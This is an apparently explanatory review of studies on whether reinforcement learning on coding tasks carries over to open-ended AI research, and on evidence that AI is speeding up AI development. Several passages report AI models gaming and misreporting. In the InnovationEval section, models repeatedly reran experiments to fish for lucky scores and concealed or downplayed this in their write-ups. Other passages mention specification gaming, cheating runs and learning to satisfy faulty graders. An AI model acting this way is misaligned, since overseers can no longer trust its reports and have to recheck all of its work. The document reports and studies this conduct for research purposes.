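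Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned how to finish work more than it gained new knowledge. They cite their earlier experiment, in which training a weaker model on office work, with no software tasks, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. That gain is hard to explain as skill at a single type of coding task.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) makes it less clear which habits matter. The agents succeeded more often on tasks where they checked the result before declaring the task finished. But when Yao and colleagues added a reward for checking, the agent checked more often and scored no better overall. Checking may be more common when an attempt is already going well. A penalty for repeating nearly identical commands did improve performance.

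### Terminal practice that helped with mathematics

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on command-line tasks could also improve its performance on quite different problems. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, generated 13,565 command-line tasks and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B on them. The model's score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72.2% to 93.3% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME math exams.

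Both AIME scores come from a model with access to a terminal. The untrained model scored 67.5% without one, so access alone added about five points. After training, the model had learned to use the terminal on geometry problems, which the untrained model did not do. Ivison and colleagues did not report the trained model's score without the terminal, so the result shows that the model got better at using a tool for mathematics, but its mathematical reasoning may not have improved. They also did not run a control with a meaningless reward, which matters because such rewards had raised an older Qwen model's mathematics scores.

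On Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks much closer to the training tasks than SWE-bench is, the model's score rose from 49.4% to 65.6%. The gain on SWE-bench was 0.56 times as large in percentage points and 0.55 times as large in log-odds, so more than half of the improvement at command-line work carried over to repairing real software. This transfer ratio is unusually clean because the starting scores on the two benchmarks were similar, which means the choice of scale hardly matters.

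The gains also carried over to three harnesses that Ivison and colleagues had not used in training. The score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose by 8 to 14 points in those harnesses, compared with 16 in the training harness. Varying the harness during training may help further. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training a model on GitHub issues with several sets of tools and prompts, and reports better performance across all of them.

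### Imitation against reinforcement

In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce recorded attempts, usually from a stronger model, instead of learning from its own attempts. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that imitation produces narrow skill while reinforcement learning produces broad skill.

Shibaev and colleagues' seven models fit this idea only loosely. *CodeScout* (2026), a paper about training code-search agents, classifies the training methods of four of the seven as imitation and that of DeepSWE-Preview as reinforcement. DeepSWE-Preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, was the only one of the seven to improve on most of the outside tests. But it gained at most 4.5 points on any of them, and it started from a different model than the other six.

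Chen and colleagues compared the two methods more directly, using the same starting model and the same mathematics problems. The larger model scored 68.8% on MATH with no extra training, 74.0% after reinforcement learning, and 42.0% after imitating written solutions. It scored only 64.2% even when it imitated solutions to the test problems themselves. Imitation clearly made this model worse, but because the model did so badly on the test it had trained for, this experiment is not a good example of what imitation can do.

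In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) got broad gains from imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the starting point for four of Shibaev and colleagues' seven models, to imitate about 4,500 recorded attempts at four artificial exercises, such as finding a function in a large project from a description. None of the exercises was a test task. The model gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 on a benchmark for writing tests and 5.1 on one for building software libraries. R2EGym-32B-Agent, which started from the same model and trained on issue-fixing itself, had gained 27.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

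Xie and colleagues found that an exercise transferred well only if its output had the same form as the final task's. An exercise about finding code, for example, transferred well when the agent had to edit a file, but not when it only had to write a plan. This fits the result of the agent experiment on Django. For a model that starts at 7% on SWE-bench Verified, much of what transfers is the ability to search a project and edit it successfully.

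Imitation can also help one model and harm another. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B and the much stronger Qwen 3.5 9B to imitate the same large collection of recordings. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the weaker model rose from 7.3% to 16.4%, while the stronger one fell from 41.9% to 31.3%. The researchers suspect that many of the recordings came from models too weak to teach the stronger model. The gains from imitation are therefore not inherently limited to the tasks it trains on, though imitation more easily overwrites skills that a model already has.

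### Variety, verifiers and the starting model

If transfer came mainly from variety in the training tasks, training on a single kind of task should work badly. Ivison and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning method to train Qwen 3.5 9B separately on 13 collections. The table shows five of them. A balance of 1 means a collection is spread evenly over nine subject areas.

| Training tasks | Balance | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
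|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 0.36 | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| CLI-Gym | 0.28 | 61.6% | 24.6% |
| SWE-smith | 0.15 | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| Endless Terminals | 0.48 | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| Tmax | 1.00 | 65.6% | 29.6% |

Training on the most varied collection produced the largest gains, but SWE-smith, in which 95% of the tasks are software engineering, produced about two-thirds as much gain on Terminal-Bench Lite and three-quarters as much on Terminal-Bench 2.1. TerminalTraj is more varied than SWE-smith but did much worse. The collections also differ in size, difficulty and quality, so the table cannot isolate the effect of variety, but it shows that training on a narrow set of tasks can improve other work.

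Two of Shibaev and colleagues' seven models had also been trained to imitate recordings of SWE-smith tasks, but they mostly got worse on the outside tests. The same source of tasks therefore gave narrow gains in their study and broad gains in the SWE-smith result. The studies used different training methods and starting models, and Shibaev and colleagues' outside tests asked for single answers without an agent's tools, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

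Yao and colleagues tested variety more directly. They divided a collection of command-line tasks into eight subject areas and trained an agent on progressively fewer of them. Training on four areas worked as well as training on all eight. With only two, debugging and system administration, performance fell but stayed well above its level before training, and the agent still improved in areas it had not practised. The two-area training set also had far fewer tasks, about 800, which may explain the drop.

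Variety mattered more in the imitation training that came before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same number of recordings, about 13,600, from either a narrow or a wide range of tasks. The copies scored about the same at first, but after identical reinforcement learning, the one trained on the wider range was well ahead. Because the copies otherwise had the same training, this experiment does isolate the effect of variety.

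There is also fairly direct evidence that verifier quality affects how much training helps. A language model judged that 76% of Ivison and colleagues' original tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and that another 11% gave away the answer. Ivison and colleagues had a model repair the tasks and discarded about 7% of them. Training on the original tasks raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score by 10.4 points, while training on the repaired tasks raised it by 16.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gains were 6.8 and 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

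Yao and colleagues filtered the original Tmax collection instead of repairing it. Training on the fewer than 30% of tasks they kept gave average gains about twice as large as those from the full collection on Terminal-Bench Lite, and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. However, they also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, and they took the full collection's scores from the *Tmax* paper. The larger gains may therefore partly reflect more suitable difficulty and differences in set-up, as well as better verifiers.

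Faulty graders can raise a model's scores on familiar tasks while lowering them on unfamiliar ones. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues gave an agent partial credit on a collection of tasks with many faulty graders. Its scores rose on tasks like the training ones and fell on outside benchmarks, apparently because it had learned to satisfy some of the checks and stop early. A copy with the wider imitation training improved on both. Mehta and colleagues also gave partial credit, but their tasks came from experts and most had a regression gate.

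The effect of the starting model's strength is harder to separate from the effect of task difficulty. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, Terminal-Bench Lite scores rose by 11 points for a model with 2 billion parameters, 21 for one with 4 billion and 16 for one with 9 billion, but by only 3 for Qwen 3.6 27B, which started at 74.2%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 43.6% to 43.9%. Strong models can still improve on other coding work if the training tasks are hard enough and their verifiers are sound. Yao and colleagues got a larger gain from the same 27B model with their filtered tasks, and Mehta and colleagues' model gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from a start of 67.4%.

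## Whether coding gains carry over to open-ended research

A model that has improved at many kinds of coding may still be poor at choosing an experiment or noticing that one has failed. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some train a model with a verifier and then test it on work that no verifier can grade. Others give a finished model a real research problem and ask experts to judge the result. The training experiments can show what caused an improvement, but the best of them tested models on conversation, not research. Although the research tests are closer to what forecasters care about, they provide little evidence about the effect of any particular kind of training.

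### Verifiers and reward models

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers with *reward models*. A reward model is a second language model trained on human preferences to score answers without an answer key. Companies use reward models to train chatbots because no program can check whether advice is good.

Comparisons of this kind usually change the questions and the reward together, because verifiers are used for mathematics problems and reward models for chat. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They used the same learning algorithm to train copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 5,000 web questions (mostly on science and engineering) or 5,000 chat requests.

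| Training questions | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

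The two chat scores are percentages of requests on which a judge model preferred the answer to a fixed rival's.

The choice of training made little difference for mathematics and coding. The chat-trained model never saw an answer key, yet its gain was 93% of the mathematics-verifier model's on MATH-500 and 98% on HumanEval. It fell further behind on MBPP, another coding benchmark, where it gained 12.3 points to the verifier model's 17.0, and on the AIME, where it gained 4.0 to 6.6. When such different rewards improve scores this much, training has probably brought out habits the base model already had. Shao and colleagues' coin-toss experiment suggested the same thing.

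Chat performance depended much more on the type of training. Training on mathematics with a verifier still improved it, so some transfer went in both directions. On AlpacaEval, the improvement was 45% of the gain from chat training, and on Arena-Hard it was 71%. Measured in log-odds, the shares are 63% and 68%.

However, most of this transfer may be a one-off gain. A base model has not learned to hold a conversation, and almost any training might teach it to answer the question it was asked. Training on 1,000 chat requests brought the AlpacaEval score to 34.8, about where the verifier runs ended. With 5,000 requests it reached 61.2 and showed no sign of levelling off. More training with a verifier had no such effect. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3. Most of its mathematics and coding scores were not much higher than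 those of the smaller runs either, so benchmark scores and open-ended ability both seem to have levelled off. The comparison therefore doesn't show a widening gap between them.

Verifier training can also reduce some open-ended skill. Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model a second round of training on mathematics with a verifier. Its MATH-500 score rose by 1.2 points, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 9. But its Arena-Hard score did not fall, and a second round on web questions did almost no damage.

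The overall pattern held in a model twice the size and with a different judge. The experiment is still very different from AI research, because the models gave single answers without tools or extended reasoning, the verifier runs contained almost no programming, and good conversation is not research skill. But it suggests why research might lag behind coding. Models rewarded only for their final answers failed to learn much of the quality that the reward didn't check, while models rewarded for that quality learned it quickly.

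### Good engineering, rejected papers

A direct test of research needs a question whose answer no model has seen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and had the people who wrote the paper review the agent's answer. They call this a shadow evaluation.

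One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model, which makes predictions from tables, has changed in character. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each project, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs, full internet access and several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

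The engineering went better than expected. The agent read the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that it would get stuck on errors. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agent's early hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas, so the trouble began with what the agent did next:

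- On the persona question, it planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours.
- On the tabular question, it considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example".

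The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it never rethought the project. In one run, it declared the work finished with seven hours left, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

In Epoch's terms, the agent could Build and Run but was poor at Decide, Design, Analyze and Communicate. Build and Run are also the categories that a program can grade most easily. Training on verifiable tasks may have improved only the gradeable parts of research, or those parts may simply be easier. The study's results fit both explanations equally well.

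The agent produced some minor findings that interested the reviewers. In the persona project, for instance, it found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make the model misbehave more widely.

### How much two rejections can show

Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. If each of an agent's papers had a 50% chance of acceptance, two papers would both be rejected a quarter of the time. The reviews and logs are stronger evidence than the number of rejections, because the same mistakes appeared in both projects.

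The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They published the expert reviews, and for the paper that has since become public they also released the agent's work, so other experts can check whether the reviewers were unfair. Some of the faults were objective. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant rejection without review.

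Harness crashes may have hurt the agent's work in the main experiment, where it had to restart from its notes 14 times in one project and five times in the other. To test this, the team gave the tabular question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol found real data of the right kind, which Opus had hardly used, but its experiments were again too small to settle the question, and it contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

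The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. The original researchers worked on their papers for months, and a skilled person given six days might have been rejected too. Length alone could even explain the result. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, or 71 hours if it left out the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose that each project amounts to 500 hours of skilled work. With its usual steepness, METR's curve would then give Sol only a 4% to 16% chance of success, even if research were no harder for AI than coding work of the same length. (The agents had to answer just one question from each paper, so 500 hours may be too high.)

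Task length is a less convincing explanation given how the agents failed. Opus made its worst decisions in the first day and then left much of its budget unused. It also coped with long stretches of engineering. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar set-up with an older model, Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app by itself. When Opus gave up on a research idea after one small test, the cause therefore seems to have been something other than difficulty with long tasks.

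### Looking for a method that people had already found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which required a discovery instead of a paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have seen it.

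Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous estimate, but it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from methods Epoch ruled out of scope. Epoch adjusted for both and credited Sol with 15%, which seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought essentially no improvement.

Both models overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, deliberately exploiting the regressional form of the Goodhart effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. A person would therefore have to check all the work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

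Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Opus started with attractive claims and dropped them when its experiments failed. The difference from InnovationEval may come from the models, but the tasks differed too. InnovationEval gave the models a number to beat, and rerunning an experiment can raise a number by luck. The goal in the shadow evaluations was a paper that experts would accept, and rerunning an experiment does little to make a paper more convincing. If the tasks explain the difference, models trained heavily to raise measurable scores may be least trustworthy on research with a measurable target.

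Models released while Epoch was finishing the study had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying that its work was based on an existing method. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results. Fable 5 did not match the published score even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

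Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out. That seems right, but part of the trouble may again be poor judgement. Fable 5.1 gave up on an effective method because its first few attempts failed, much as Opus had discarded its hypotheses in the shadow evaluations. A researcher with better judgement would have suspected a fault in the implementation before doubting the method.

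InnovationEval also has weaknesses. It uses one human discovery, which Epoch chose because it had worked. Most research projects produce nothing as good, so a human team with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO might also have failed. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its poor result. The search for a technique is open-ended, but a program can measure the final result, so a company could train models on similar tasks. A higher score would then be weaker evidence of general research skill.

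A larger test found similar results for current models. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. The models had 12 hours for each challenge and had to develop their own experiments and measures of success. With 25 challenges, bad luck on one or two affects the results far less than in a study of two papers.

### Whether research skill is rising

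All these results measure the level of research skill, and a skill at a low level can still be improving quickly. The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments solved 2% of the tasks, but coding ability improved quickly soon afterward. Researchers have to repeat the same test on successive models to measure how fast research skill is growing.

METR has done this with the job of designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The designs improved noticeably, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, so the bar must be lower than real usefulness. In another of METR's tests of judgement, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging an argument is more like interpreting an ambiguous experiment than fixing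 code, though few AI researchers need to evaluate philosophy.

Other repeated tests show faster or clearer progress, but on tasks that a program can grade. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to turn a base model into a useful assistant. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that scores on this benchmark rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 within about six months.

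The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a change in the kind of ideas models produce when asked to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by adjusting the length of the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas into a stronger existing solution. According to the title, Fable was also the best at specification gaming, which is closely related to reward hacking.

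Another weakness, the failure to learn from practice, has nearly disappeared. Kirgis and colleagues supported their finding about poor problem-solving with an Epoch test in which models played a complicated board game repeatedly. Models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got no better over 30 games, even though they could write notes for themselves. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 are the first models to improve substantially, within ten games. Learning from one's own failures is an important part of research, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at it. However, a board game gives clear and frequent feedback, while a failed experiment may not reveal whether the idea or the code was at fault.

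| Test | Earlier models | Later models | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing an AI evaluation | "Clearly below the bar" | "Borderline above the bar", a year later | METR's staff |
| Turning a base model into an assistant | 9.9% | 23.2%, about six months later | Automated tests |
| Speeding up training | Mostly adjusted settings | Introduced new ideas | Training time |
| Learning over repeated games | No improvement in 30 games | Substantial improvement in 10 games | The rules of the game |

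Only the first row is a repeated measurement of open-ended research work, and it consists of two verbal grades. That isn't enough to calculate a growth rate or to tell whether research skill is rising faster or slower than coding skill. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The shadow evaluations may provide a second series, because Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them on more papers with newer models. They have already found that letting Opus 4.8 reason at length before acting made its literature review and writing much better, although it still committed to weak approaches too early.

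### What a test of the training would need

None of these comparisons shows whether coding training caused the improvement, because a company may change the model's size, its data and every stage of its training between generations. Other changes could have raised research skill even if coding training lowered it.

A better experiment would give the same open-ended research questions to one model before and after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Experts would grade the resulting papers without knowing which version wrote each one. Researchers already make before-and-after comparisons with coding benchmarks, as Mehta and colleagues did, but this experiment would need many research projects. If coding practice raised the share of acceptable papers from 10% to 30%, a very large effect, researchers would need about 62 projects for each version, or 124 in total, to have an 80% chance of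 detecting it at the usual significance level. At the $3,000 that each shadow evaluation allowed for model use, the projects would cost $372,000, plus GPUs and 124 careful expert reviews.

Testing models on smaller questions would take fewer resources. Researchers could ask a model which of two planned experiments would better settle a question, or show it ten days of results and ask whether to continue. Experts could prepare hundreds of these choices from finished projects that were never made public. The test would not detect the agents' habit of ignoring good advice during a project, but it could show whether coding practice improves how well models judge research in the abstract. It would also provide enough data to compare an old and a new model with equal coding scores.

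### Training research judgement directly

If coding practice does not improve research judgement, companies can try to train that judgement directly. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes an independent project that partly does this. An agent proposes a change to a file, the system runs the experiment on a remote machine, and the measured result becomes the reward. In the main example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model practised improving a small language model's training script. The Qwen model was trained with SDPO, the technique that Epoch had asked other models to discover.

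This teaches a model to propose changes that improve results, which is part of research. But the task is still verifiable. A human chooses the measure, and every experiment quickly produces a clear number, so the model gets no practice in deciding what to measure or whether a disappointing result should end a project.

To go further, a company would need a grader for research quality. People could grade it, but reinforcement learning uses very many attempts. Mehta and colleagues' coding run took 108 steps with 128 rollouts each, or about 13,800 rollouts. The same number of six-day research projects, each with $3,000 of model use, would cost about $41 million. A leading company could afford that, but if each review took an expert two days, the reviewing would take about 110 working years.

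An AI reviewer is the obvious substitute, and the shadow evaluations are somewhat encouraging. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it noticed many of the faults that experts considered most serious. Kirgis and colleagues think a model may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, reinforcement learning with a reliable AI judge could bring quick progress. But they also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

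The agent's reviewer mostly recommended a weak rejection for papers that the experts rejected outright. It listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, as if they were all about equally important. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that opinion too much weight. Strong optimisation against such a reviewer would probably produce papers that score well and describe their weaknesses carefully but leave the central question unanswered.

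Records of human peer review could help train a better judge, but they are noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. With enough reviews, random disagreement averages out, but shared biases remain. If reviewers generally prefer polished writing or fashionable topics, a reward model trained on their reviews will learn those preferences along with whatever the reviewers know about good research.

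Yin and colleagues' results suggest that progress could be quick once a good judge existed. Their chat training produced large open-ended gains from only 5,000 requests. A model they trained on an equal mixture of mathematics and chat, using one reward model, kept almost all its mathematics gains and reached 54.0 on AlpacaEval. A company might therefore be able to add research training without giving up much coding skill. Research skill could then jump even if years of coding practice had hardly improved it, and a forecast that extended its slow earlier growth would be too low. But chat is much easier to judge than research, because people can compare two chat answers in minutes, whereas the value of a research decision may not be clear for months.

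Researchers could begin by testing the AI reviewers on good work, starting with the two papers that the human researchers already wrote on the questions used in the shadow evaluations. If the reviewers rate those papers no higher than the agent's attempts, they are useless as a reward. A company would have a grader worth training against if the reviewers consistently preferred the human papers across many more such pairs, without relying on style.

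## Evidence from inside AI companies and from new discoveries

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. If training on coding tasks had raised little except benchmark scores, that research should not be going much faster. Several organisations tried to measure its pace in 2026. In the same year, AI systems settled well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. Leaked answers cannot explain these results, because the problems had not been solved before.

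### A faster year at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark results, training data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

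The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends a good deal on which models are included and what shape of trend the analyst allows.

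| Analysis | Pace after the change, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| An earlier estimate, before METR added recent internal models | about 1.7 |
| A one-off jump, then a steeper line | 1.63 |

The third row comes from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the fourth from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

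METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that the reasons for crediting AI are among the missing parts (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Even the full evidence may not show how much AI contributed, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the amount.

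The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The ordinary Epoch index also shows Anthropic's progress roughly doubling in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had done the same in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents then because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the training itself caused the acceleration, which would have happened even if no researcher had worked faster.

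*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the source of the table's last row, redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of Anthropic models. A jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Together, these objections make a real acceleration of some size likely but leave its cause open.

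### An index made of benchmarks

AECI is built from verifiable tasks, so using it to show that research has sped up is partly circular. If AI helps Anthropic's staff produce twice as many training environments, the models get more practice and the index rises faster. AI would then have accelerated progress on the index, even if most of the extra gain were target-specific skill, which does not help with other kinds of work.

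EconoTimes reports that METR itself said benchmark overfitting could have raised its estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, had raised a similar worry that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so score higher on them than in Epoch's independent tests. But overfitting can explain the acceleration only if overfitting grew faster after October 2025 than before.

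Some of the evidence METR saw could avoid the circularity. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of sources, which includes data on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Practice on coding tasks can't make an earlier pretraining run more efficient. METR's confidence may therefore be based on better evidence than the public index, but readers can't tell how much better.

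Another check is to ask how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. For a researcher speed-up of $L$ and a share $w$ of past progress that came from algorithms, overall progress is faster by a factor of

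$$(1-w) + w\sqrt{L}$$

Cotra's figures correspond to a $w$ between one half and two-thirds.

| Researcher speed-up ($L$) | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 to 2.4 |

Cotra estimates a researcher speed-up of perhaps tenfold, after allowing for some uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and for good ideas getting harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up some Anthropic staff reported in informal Slack polls. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

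Other estimates are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions the same figure implies researchers are working more than twice as fast, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but had become less sure because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

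Making researchers twice as fast would explain only about a quarter of a doubling in overall progress. Kwa's figure is a minimum, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the doubling. But if the true speed-up is closer to twofold than tenfold, something other than faster researchers produced most of the rise in the index.

### A race against the clock

Hours of human work are a better unit than points on an index, because an hour saved is the same amount anywhere on the scale. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used this unit, in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result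 that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Random assignment prevents better researchers from choosing the better model. Fixing the task prevents people from drifting towards work that AI does well, which can lead them to write more code or run more experiments without much benefit. The study compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger.

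The task, however, is one of the most easily graded in AI research. The result can be measured with a clock, and a company could train on thousands of similar tasks. Anthropic regularly gives new models a similar test, in which they speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could make it run about 52 times as fast. The pilot shows that this sort of skill saves people real time. A second pilot, on a task such as deciding which of several failed experiments to retry, would test whether the time savings extend to the rest of research.

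### Success rates on the companies' own work

Tasks that employees hand to AI agents are messier than benchmark tasks. The most detailed public data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the time-horizon trend. Naam converted scores on the Epoch index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with the companies' internal horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's larger ratios, 133 and 177, mix different models because they compare the companies' figures with a 26.7-hour estimate for the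 best model available in September. Dividing that estimate by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The gap depends heavily on the success rate. If agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks that take two to four hours, OpenAI's 50% horizon should be a little under two and a half hours. The 50% entry in the first row below is a rough estimate based on METR's usual five-to-one ratio between 50% and 80% horizons.

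| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from index scores | about 33 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Tasks delegated at OpenAI | about 2.4 hours | 12 minutes |
| Ratio | about 14 | 33 |

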